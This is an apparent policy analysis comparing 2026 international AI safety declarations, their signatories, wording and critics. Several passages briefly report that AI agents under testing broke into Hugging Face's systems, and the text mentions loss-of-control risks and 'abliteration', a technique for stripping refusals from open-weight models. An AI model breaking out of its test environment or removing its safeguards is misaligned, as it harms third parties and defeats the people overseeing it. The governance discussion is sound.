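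Britain's claim to third place has usually been economic. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called the country the world's third-largest AI market, which is a measure of business activity, not of who trains the best models. Before the Paris meeting in November 2026, Burnham instead offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). His offer rests on Britain's record in state testing, which is hard to match, and does not depend on the awkward question of whether Google DeepMind is British.

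President Macron has cited the scale of planned investment to argue for France's standing in AI. In February 2025 he announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France and compared it, relative to the country's size, with Stargate, an American plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Planned investment is weak evidence because companies can delay or cancel projects, and Mistral's models are a better argument for ranking France third.

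India has objected to its ranking more directly. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, rejected a classification that put India in a second group of AI powers and said the country belonged in the first. He attributed the classification to the International Monetary Fund, whose head, Kristalina Georgieva, was on the same panel. He cited Stanford's rankings and argued that countries would earn their return by putting AI to use, and that mid-sized models were mostly good enough for that.

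Vaishnaw's argument is reasonable if a ranking is meant to predict which economies will gain most from AI. For that purpose, a country's engineers and its companies' willingness to adopt the technology may matter more than the size of its largest model. His argument is weaker for a safety framework, because a government with no frontier models under its authority cannot withhold one. India has a better case for a seat on other grounds, such as the number of people there who would be exposed to a serious incident.

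Some governments want influence without claiming to be frontier AI powers. In a speech at Chatham House, a London think tank, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, argued for European computing capacity by comparing it to Finland's emergency stocks. She said this had "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI" (*Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*).

### Who signed the Call for Control

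Press reports give different totals for the Call for Control, mostly because they count different things. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 signatories from the launch on 21 September. President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other 19 signatories each represent a different country, bringing the total to 20 countries plus the Commission.

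Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission. One gets 21 by leaving out von der Leyen and counting Finland twice. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly reported 22 leaders. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), has "22 leaders from 20 countries". The country count is right, but the 22 leaders include von der Leyen. Not all the signatories lead governments, since Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

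The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although its own list includes Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. China, Japan, South Korea and India, which do most of Asia's work on AI, had not signed.

France did not sign the Call for Control at the launch. Its name is missing from the Finnish list, Le Monde Informatique reported its absence on 23 September, and ChannelNews wrote a day later that it had not yet signed. The Call remained open, so a later French signature is possible. The Paris Call, which France wrote up seven weeks after the launch, credits the Call for Control with helping to prepare the ground, but that does not make France a signatory.

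Le Monde Informatique cautioned that not signing a text is different from opposing it. ChannelNews suggested that France and Britain might want to launch their own text instead of signing someone else's. Later events fit this explanation well. Macron held his meeting in November, and Burnham is preparing the Manchester Compact.

Britain, France, India and South Korea, which have the most prominent claims to a place beside or just behind the leading AI powers, were absent from the Call for Control at its launch. Ambition may be part of the reason, since a government that sees itself as a frontier AI power has less to gain from joining a list led by two small Nordic countries than from writing the rules. This is only a guess for India and South Korea, whose governments may have had different reasons.

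### Who took part in Paris, and who signed

Macron's meeting on 9 November followed up on talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. About fifty people took part, in person or by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Macron and leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also joined, along with representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the French presidency's list contained no official representative of the EU. This is odd, because the EU writes the AI rules that apply in France.

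Taking part did not commit anyone to the declaration. Bessent's presence shows that the US government was willing to listen, but the United States is not on any of the published lists of signatories.

Those lists differ on three other countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of the meeting, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Al Bayan names the same six. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

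Late signatures would explain the difference. Canada noted on its page that the list was still being updated, and its copy of the text seems to come from an earlier draft. The Canadian copy calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", so the Dutch list accompanies the newer wording.

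A clerical mistake would also explain it. The nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part, so an official may have copied the attendance list. The Dutch page also leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that Canada lists as a signatory, along with four civil society groups. A simple update would have kept them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews, whereas Stubb explicitly confirmed Finland's support for the declaration.

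Six signatures are well supported, but the only evidence for the other three is one government's page. Statements from the governments of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone would settle whether those countries signed. Britain's statement is the most important because its AI Security Institute could do much of the testing that the declaration calls for.

The companies that signed come from a wider set of countries than the six governments. Both lists include the American companies Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Britain's Synthesia. Two of the leading frontier developers have accepted a declaration that their own government has not. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing. The American signatures are useful, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise more easily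 than a government can repeal a law.

### The memberships side by side

The table groups countries with the same record. It shows the Call for Control at its launch and the Paris Call as of 10 November 2026.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bletchley second-day group | Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
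| Australia, Germany, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Commission) | – |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Britain, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Dutch list only |
| Italy, South Korea, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland, Kenya, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
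| Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Ukraine | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Bahrain, Finland, Norway | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Sierra Leone | – | – | – | – | Dutch list only |

Canada is the only country in every column. Ten of the twenty countries behind the Call for Control were not on the Bletchley list, including the Call's two sponsors, Finland and Norway. So the new proposals come largely from governments that had little part in the first summit.

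France is the only one of the Paris Call's six confirmed signatories that had not already signed the Call for Control. If Britain and Japan also signed, the Paris Call gained two members of the old inner group that had stayed out in September, which would be a much bigger achievement for Macron.

### A small group or a universal body

The first argument for a small group is that only a few governments can order a frontier developer to stop. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 82% of the world's AI computing power is located in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of it. The other 18% is in the rest of the world, which includes the twenty countries behind the Call for Control.

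A small group is also easier to run because it has fewer relationships to manage. Two governments have one, ten have 45 (one for each pair), and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. A central agency that deals with each member separately removes the need to manage most of these relationships, but somebody first has to persuade the members to create it.

FIIA, an international affairs research institute in Helsinki, describes mutual risk reduction as a pragmatic starting point for great powers that want to regulate AI safety. The approach is appealing because it doesn't require rivals to like or trust each other much. An American company's runaway agent could damage Chinese networks, or vice versa, so each government gains if the other's developers are more careful.

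An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out the 18% of computing power located elsewhere, which is nearly twice China's share. A developer a few months behind the leader also needs far less compute than the leader did, so a company that wanted to escape a strict agreement could move its training to a third country and lose only a few months. Supporters of a small group can answer that Washington and Beijing could make their companies follow the same rules abroad, and that the United States could restrict chip sales to anyone who helped those companies evade the rules. This answer is fairly good for new training runs, but it doesn't address open-weight models that are already published.

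Countries without frontier models also have information that the countries building them need. If an agent running on a server in California breaks into a hospital network in Nairobi, the Kenyan authorities may be the first to notice. A group limited to model-building states would have no regular way to hear from them. In a post that The Straits Times quoted, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave a similar reason for Singapore's signature, saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

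The other complaint is about fairness. The Call for Control asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Governments outside a small group would have reason to suspect that its rules protected the members' companies from new competitors. They might also refuse to enforce rules they had no part in writing.

These arguments favor a universal body. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear technology, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). António Guterres supports exploring such an institution through the United Nations and has called global cooperation "indispensable", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control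 of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

Time is the main difficulty. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work about three and a half years later, in July 1957. Epoch AI estimates that the AI frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by 49 points in three and a half years, more than the roughly 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

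AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, thinks a global agreement is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Existing laws can be applied sooner than a new agreement, and those on computer intrusion address conduct like the July breach of Hugging Face. But punishing a past intrusion would not establish how capable a model a company may safely train. European and American authorities would also have little power over a Chinese developer that does no business in either place.

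A second problem with a universal body is that when dozens of governments must agree on a text, any of them can ask for weaker wording. The New Delhi declaration shows how much this can dilute an agreement. ChannelNews reported that Dario Amodei presented his proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons as a narrow first agreement that every member could support. This approach would probably work for promises that require little of governments. Universal support would be much harder to get for a limit on training, which would place a heavy burden on the leading countries and none on most others.

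The IAEA's history suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Twelve governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, negotiated its statute, and a conference of 81 countries then approved it. Membership is open to all states, but the statute reserves seats on the governing board for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also gives a seat to the most advanced country in each region not represented among the ten. An AI agency with the same design could reserve board seats for the leading model-builders and still guarantee places for Africa and South America.

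Such a design would make the dispute over frontier AI powers a dispute over who gets seats. The IAEA's outgoing board decides which countries are most advanced. An AI agency would need a similar procedure, and India, South Korea, Britain and France would each have reason to push for the criterion that favors them. Regional seats would ease the problem for India, but less so for Britain and France, which are in the same region.

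For now, the Call for Control and the Paris Call fit neither model. They are open coalitions, mostly of middle powers, so they can agree quickly but cannot bind the most important developers. If the United States or China joined later, it would be accepting rules that others wrote, which large states seldom like to do. Burnham's G20 plan avoids this problem by including both in the negotiation from the start, but the G20 works by consensus, so either of them could block the result.

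## What the leaders' joint proposals ask for

The Call for Control makes three requests in fewer than 250 words. The Paris Call is nearly four times as long and consists mainly of promises by governments and companies about their own conduct. The Manchester Compact had no agreed text at the start of December 2026, only four principles and a date. None of the three is a treaty, so a signatory that does nothing breaks no law. Much therefore depends on wording, such as whether the signatories "commit" to a step or only "recognize" its value.

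### The Call for Control

In the text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders first ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified people who do not work for the developer. These evaluators should have "sufficient access" to assess the risks.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a test is mandatory when someone with authority over the company requires it. The leaders neither promised to pass a law requiring tests at home nor asked other governments to pass one. A company can require its own staff to run tests, as the companies that signed the Seoul pledge in effect agreed to do, but it can also change its own rules. A promise to legislate would have been a stronger commitment, though many of the leaders would have needed their parliaments' consent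 to keep it.

"Sufficient access" is just as vague. An evaluator who can only type questions into the public version of a model will learn less than one who can switch off its safeguards or read the records of earlier tests. The leaders did not specify which level of access evaluators should get, or who would settle a dispute between an evaluator who wants more access and a company that wants to protect its secrets.

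The first request also mentions only the period before deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was evaluating them, so a duty to test models before release would not have prevented the breach. A rule on how developers isolate their models during tests would have been more relevant. The leaders did not ask for such a rule, though a company could include one in its safety protocols.

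The Call's second request is for governments and "regional organisations", a phrase that covers the EU, to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. The leaders left the details for later, including what makes an incident serious, who has to report it and how quickly. The Call also asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This would probably be the most expensive part of the Call, because testers need salaries and computing power, but the Call offers no money. It may also be the most useful part for signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no frontier developers to regulate.

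The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers extra precautions, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Enabling verification is a smaller job than verifying, because an institution could do it by publishing inspection methods and training inspectors, without entering a data centre itself.

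Under the Call, governments would hold a meeting when a model crossed a threshold. This is a milder consequence than under the Seoul pledge, which can require a company to abandon a model. The meeting could still be valuable, because an automatic trigger would bring governments together before anyone was hurt and without one state having to accuse another. But the institution would first have to find out that a model had crossed the threshold, and usually only the developer knows early. The third request therefore depends on how well companies and governments carry out the first two.

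As Hindustan Times pointed out, the Call does not create a UN agency or make testing compulsory worldwide, and governments would have to negotiate the thresholds. The leaders also did not mention slowing development or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Several of the Call's critics consider recursive self-improvement the most urgent danger.

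### The Paris Call

The Paris Call has three commitments. The table separates what signatories firmly promised from what they only recognised or agreed to explore. It uses the text published by the Dutch government.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Softer language |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Everyone: set up a common framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository | The role of existing networks of testing institutes |
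| Responsibility and accountability | Everyone: ensure compliance with national safety standards. Developers: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build shutdown mechanisms | Governments: the need for clear liability rules. Developers: the risk that users strip out safeguards, and the importance of internal monitoring |
| Information sharing and early warning | Everyone: share information and report incidents. Governments: offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | A common classification of incidents, and a possible "cooperation mechanism" |

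The common framework would cover dangerous misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also cover the risks of growing AI autonomy, including loss of control. Signatories want it to build on existing work, such as that of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the network of safety institutes planned in Seoul.

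Publishing findings in a standard format would help outsiders interpret them. When two institutes test the same model with different tools and time limits, outsiders cannot tell whether a difference in scores reflects the model or the method. The exception for sensitive findings is reasonable, since nobody should publish working instructions for an attack. However, the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive. The most alarming results are the most likely to be withheld, so the public record could look more reassuring than the full one. The repository might include test tools and protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. However, developers can train on published tests, on purpose or by accident, which makes the scores less meaningful.

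The second commitment has the strongest wording. Signatories promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation. The standards are those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires much more of developers under demanding regulators. A developer in a country without such standards could comply without changing anything.

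A second sentence on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could use the second phrase to defend whatever access it already gives. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the declaration does not establish which prevails. President Macron's summary was closer to the stronger passage. In a post reproduced in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, the first being better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

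The promise on shutdowns goes further than the Call for Control. Developers promise to build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This would cover a case like the July breach, in which the agents were still in testing. But the developers did not promise to use the mechanisms at any particular point. How effective the mechanisms are depends on the rule for when to use them, which could be a capability threshold.

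The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which leaves out open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for finding and removing the part of an open-weight model that makes it refuse harmful requests. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but do not commit to a particular safeguard. Two signatories, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, depend on open-weight models for much of their business and would probably have resisted anything stricter.

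Governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The declaration says such laws should protect the people affected and give companies "legal certainty". A clear duty to pay for all the harm a model causes would give a company certainty, but so would a low cap on what it has to pay, which could leave some of the people affected without full compensation.

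The third commitment covers early warnings as well as harm that has already happened. Signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other "precursor signals". This information could pass between companies, between governments, or from companies to governments. Signatories will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The whistleblower promise may be the easiest to check, since a government either has a secure and confidential channel or does not. A channel in Canada or Finland could receive a warning from an engineer in San Francisco, but neither government could do much to protect that engineer's job.

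### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plan on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes in everyday language:

1. People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
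2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and they report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails largely repeat the Call for Control, so the twenty countries behind the Call should find them easy to support. The fourth combines two policies that often conflict, because making AI widely available for research also makes it easier to misuse. The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to meet, because it depends on solving a difficult engineering problem, which a government can't bring about by order the way it can require companies to report incidents.

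Burnham drew on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which his own advisers had just told him how hard the problem is. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. Their four-page letter is dated 29 November, and the government published it the following afternoon.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the main passages. The directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.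 If they are right, a government could agree to the first guardrail in good faith and still have no proven way to comply with it for the next generations of models.

According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, the directors added that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If governments agreed to meet once an AI system had improved itself without human help, they could easily meet too late. A better trigger would be an earlier sign, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI systems carry out with little supervision. Only the laboratories have that figure, so governments would need to require them to report it.

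AISI has firmer numbers on hacking than on self-improvement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Task length would grow about fivefold between Burnham's speech and the Manchester summit if it doubled every five months, and would nearly triple if it doubled every eight. Either rate is a good reason to worry about cyberattacks and about agents that escape from tests. It is weaker evidence that models can run a research programme without people, because that takes different skills, including deciding which questions are worth pursuing.

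A cyberattack that had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before gave the speech more urgency. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools. He also said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown of the reports and that investigators had not established who attacked the department. Some of the rise may come from victims now looking for signs of AI when they would not have done so in the spring.

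Under the plan 10 Downing Street announced on 1 December, AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and leaders are to agree the Compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

AISI's standards will be "for discussion", so they will not bind other G20 members even if they appear on time. They could still show how serious the plan is. Negotiators could accept or amend a document that defines an incident, a test or a threshold, but a longer version of the four guardrails would leave the difficult work for 2027. The United States chairs the Miami meeting, and in September President Trump rejected a global scheme to control AI, so a warm reception there is unlikely.

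Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act. If the top score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising at its recent pace, it will increase between the speech and the summit by almost as much as the gap between the best French and Chinese models in September 2026. IBTimes UK reports that he wants international work to start as soon as the presidency begins. In the meantime, he has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation, an offer that could produce results well before any agreement does.

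Even a successful agreement at the Manchester summit would have limits. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* described the aim as a global agreement that leaders would "ratify" there, but G20 leaders normally adopt political declarations, which do not need ratification. The G20 also has no permanent secretariat, and Britain's presidency will be nearly over by the summit, so another country would have to organise most of the follow-up.

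### The three proposals side by side

The table shows the Manchester Compact as Burnham described it on 30 November 2026.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Companies, governments and regional organisations, UN members | The governments, researchers and developers taking part | G20 governments, with requests to developers |
| Main duty | Test models before deployment, allow independent evaluation, share incident reports | Build a common evaluation framework, publish findings, disclose risks, install shutdown mechanisms, share warnings | Keep AI under human control, disclose risks, report incidents, allow independent checks |
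| Trigger | Models crossing "capability thresholds", with no definition | Serious incidents and precursor signals, with no definition | None yet |
| Institution | Explore a new international one | Existing networks, and perhaps a "cooperation mechanism" | None yet; AISI drafts standards |
| Deadline | None | None | 27–28 November 2027 for the agreement, none for the duties |
| Sanction | None | None | None yet |

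The proposals all call for independent evaluation, openness about risks, and incident reporting. These duties restrict a developer least, since a company can perform all three and still release the model it had planned. The proposals differ most on institutions. The Call for Control envisages a new body, the Paris Call mostly relies on existing ones, and Burnham has not proposed one.

None of the three proposals contains a numerical threshold, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would cover xAI's Grok 4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although the two models are about equally capable. A threshold based on ability would treat them alike, but negotiators would have to agree on a test, a score and who would run the test.

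The Call for Control also does not include a budget for the new institution or for the testing capacity that every region is supposed to have. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Jonas Gahr Støre uses as a model for the institution, has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million at home for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street did not announce how much of this would go to AISI or to work with other countries.

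The third gap is that the international proposals set no reporting deadline or penalty for a developer whose agents carry out an attack. Burnham's domestic plans include both. His government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. The bill would also cover data centres and managed IT providers.

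Time pressure is a sensible explanation for these omissions. Twenty governments can agree within weeks that thresholds should exist, but could argue for years about where to set them. The Call for Control appeared about two months after the July breach became public, and a text with numbers and fines would almost certainly have taken longer. The explanation is weaker for the Manchester Compact, because its negotiators have nearly a year.

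### The Dumfries House Principles

AI companies endorsed ten even looser principles on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then arranged confidential talks. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those that helped develop the resulting principles, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", treating prudence at the frontier as common sense, and sharing the benefits and burdens fairly.

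IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reported that the Dumfries House Principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, praised them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. The principles attracted Google DeepMind and Nvidia, which are missing from the published lists of Paris Call signatories, probably because the principles ask for so little. An outsider can check whether a company has a shutdown mechanism, but could hardly prove that it had been imprudent.

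George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch that developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this is a stronger promise than anything in the Paris Call. To keep it, a company would need a rule for when to slow down, and the principles do not provide one. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice, starting by establishing who is accountable at each stage from design to decommissioning.

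### Criticism and replies

Most critics of the September statements supported their direction and wanted much stronger measures. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the Call for Control, Brakel (2026) called the proposed international institution and the on-site inspectors that Anthropic and OpenAI had suggested "excellent first steps". But he wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. He also wanted governments to spend more on hardware that could verify a future deal involving the United States and China, and warned them not to give companies a liability shield.

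The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, had gone further four days earlier. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, set out four measures for every country to adopt at once:

- licences that companies could obtain only by guaranteeing that a system is controllable and safe, both before development and before release
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
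- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from the national market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Exclusion from the market is the most practical of these for the countries that signed the Call for Control. They can use it without having a frontier developer of their own or getting anyone else's permission. But their businesses and hospitals would lose access to the excluded models, perhaps including models that protect them from cyberattacks. A small country acting alone would probably suffer more than the company it excluded. Together, the twenty signatories and the EU would be a much larger market, and a company would have to take their threat seriously.

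Aguirre's licensing plan is close to a ban in practice. AISI's directors saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, so an honest developer could not give the guarantee the licence requires for one. People who think the danger is extreme will regard that as the purpose of the licence. Others will object that the first country to adopt it would drive development elsewhere. That objection supports adopting the rule jointly rather than rejecting it.

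A halt to recursive self-improvement first needs a definition of the term. Developers already use AI to write software and run experiments, and there is no obvious point at which help with research becomes self-improvement. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the AI safety and governance groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect note that companies have already set limits for themselves but also measure and judge their own compliance. As a partial answer, the groups want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts can verify. This would be quicker than inventing a threshold from scratch, and companies would find it awkward to call their own limits unreasonable. However, a company that expects its limits to become law may write weaker ones.

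The groups welcomed the Call for Control, which they said more than 27 leaders had signed by 24 September. They also asked for an independent authority that can enforce rules, auditors who set the scope of their own tests and can publish the results, and swift public investigation of serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute also signed the groups' statement, so the two sets of criticism are not entirely independent.

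According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, later complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc also pointed out that the declaration has no shared risk limits. Compared with the September statement, the Paris Call makes progress on shutdown mechanisms, internal use and incident reporting. CeSIA's complaint is fair in other respects, because the declaration does not create a common threshold or an enforcing authority, or give auditors the right to choose their tests or publish without the developer's consent.

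Supporters of the Paris Call can reply that an enforceable text would have had fewer signatures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft might have refused to sign if it had included fines. Public promises can also gain some legal force later. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking one as a deceptive business practice. Such enforcement would work best for definite promises, such as building a shutdown mechanism, and badly for anything a company agreed to do "where appropriate".

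Brakel warned about a liability shield six weeks before the Paris Call, but the warning applies well to the declaration's phrase about legal certainty. The text neither commits governments to protecting companies from claims nor rules it out. A sentence stating that victims should receive full compensation would have resolved the ambiguity.

The main doubt about the Manchester Compact is about its membership. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. Burnham's choice of the G20 suggests he agrees.

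Some commentators think Britain's position between the two could help. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told Associated Press that Britain was not leading the world in AI but had always played a big part in international discussions. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes The Guardian's comparison with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister who was a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. The parallel is only partly encouraging, because although Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, both superpowers wanted one by then.

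Others want Britain to rely less on persuasion. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted in The Week, suggested that Britain could narrow the gap with the two leading countries by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. Harvey's idea is quicker and cheaper, and it would give Britain some influence over any developer that wants British customers. But it would do less about the danger AISI's directors described, because recursive self-improvement could happen inside a laboratory long before there was a product to sell. Regulating that stage requires cooperation from the government with authority over the laboratory, which for nearly all frontier developers is the American or Chinese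 government.

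## What the United States and China accept and refuse

The United States and China have agreed to talk to each other about AI risks, but neither had joined the Call for Control or the Paris Call by early December 2026. President Donald Trump objects to international rules on AI in principle. China's government says it wants them, as long as the United Nations has the main role in writing them.

### The American position

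In September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). In November, at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He added that it had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it.

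Trump appears to have two objections. He was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "globalist" suggests that he also dislikes the idea of a foreign body deciding what American companies may build. If he mainly fears losing the lead, he might accept a rule that slowed Chinese developers just as much. If he mainly cares about sovereignty, he would reject even a fair rule from an international body, but might make a similar deal directly with China's president, Xi Jinping. His conduct so far fits both explanations, because his agreements with Xi have put almost no burden on American developers.

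At home, Trump prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's preferred term for AI.) The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It includes Google, Meta and xAI, which are missing from the published lists of Paris Call signatories. Its value depends on what the auditors examine, because checking that a company follows its own procedures is much easier than finding out whether its model can plan a cyberattack.

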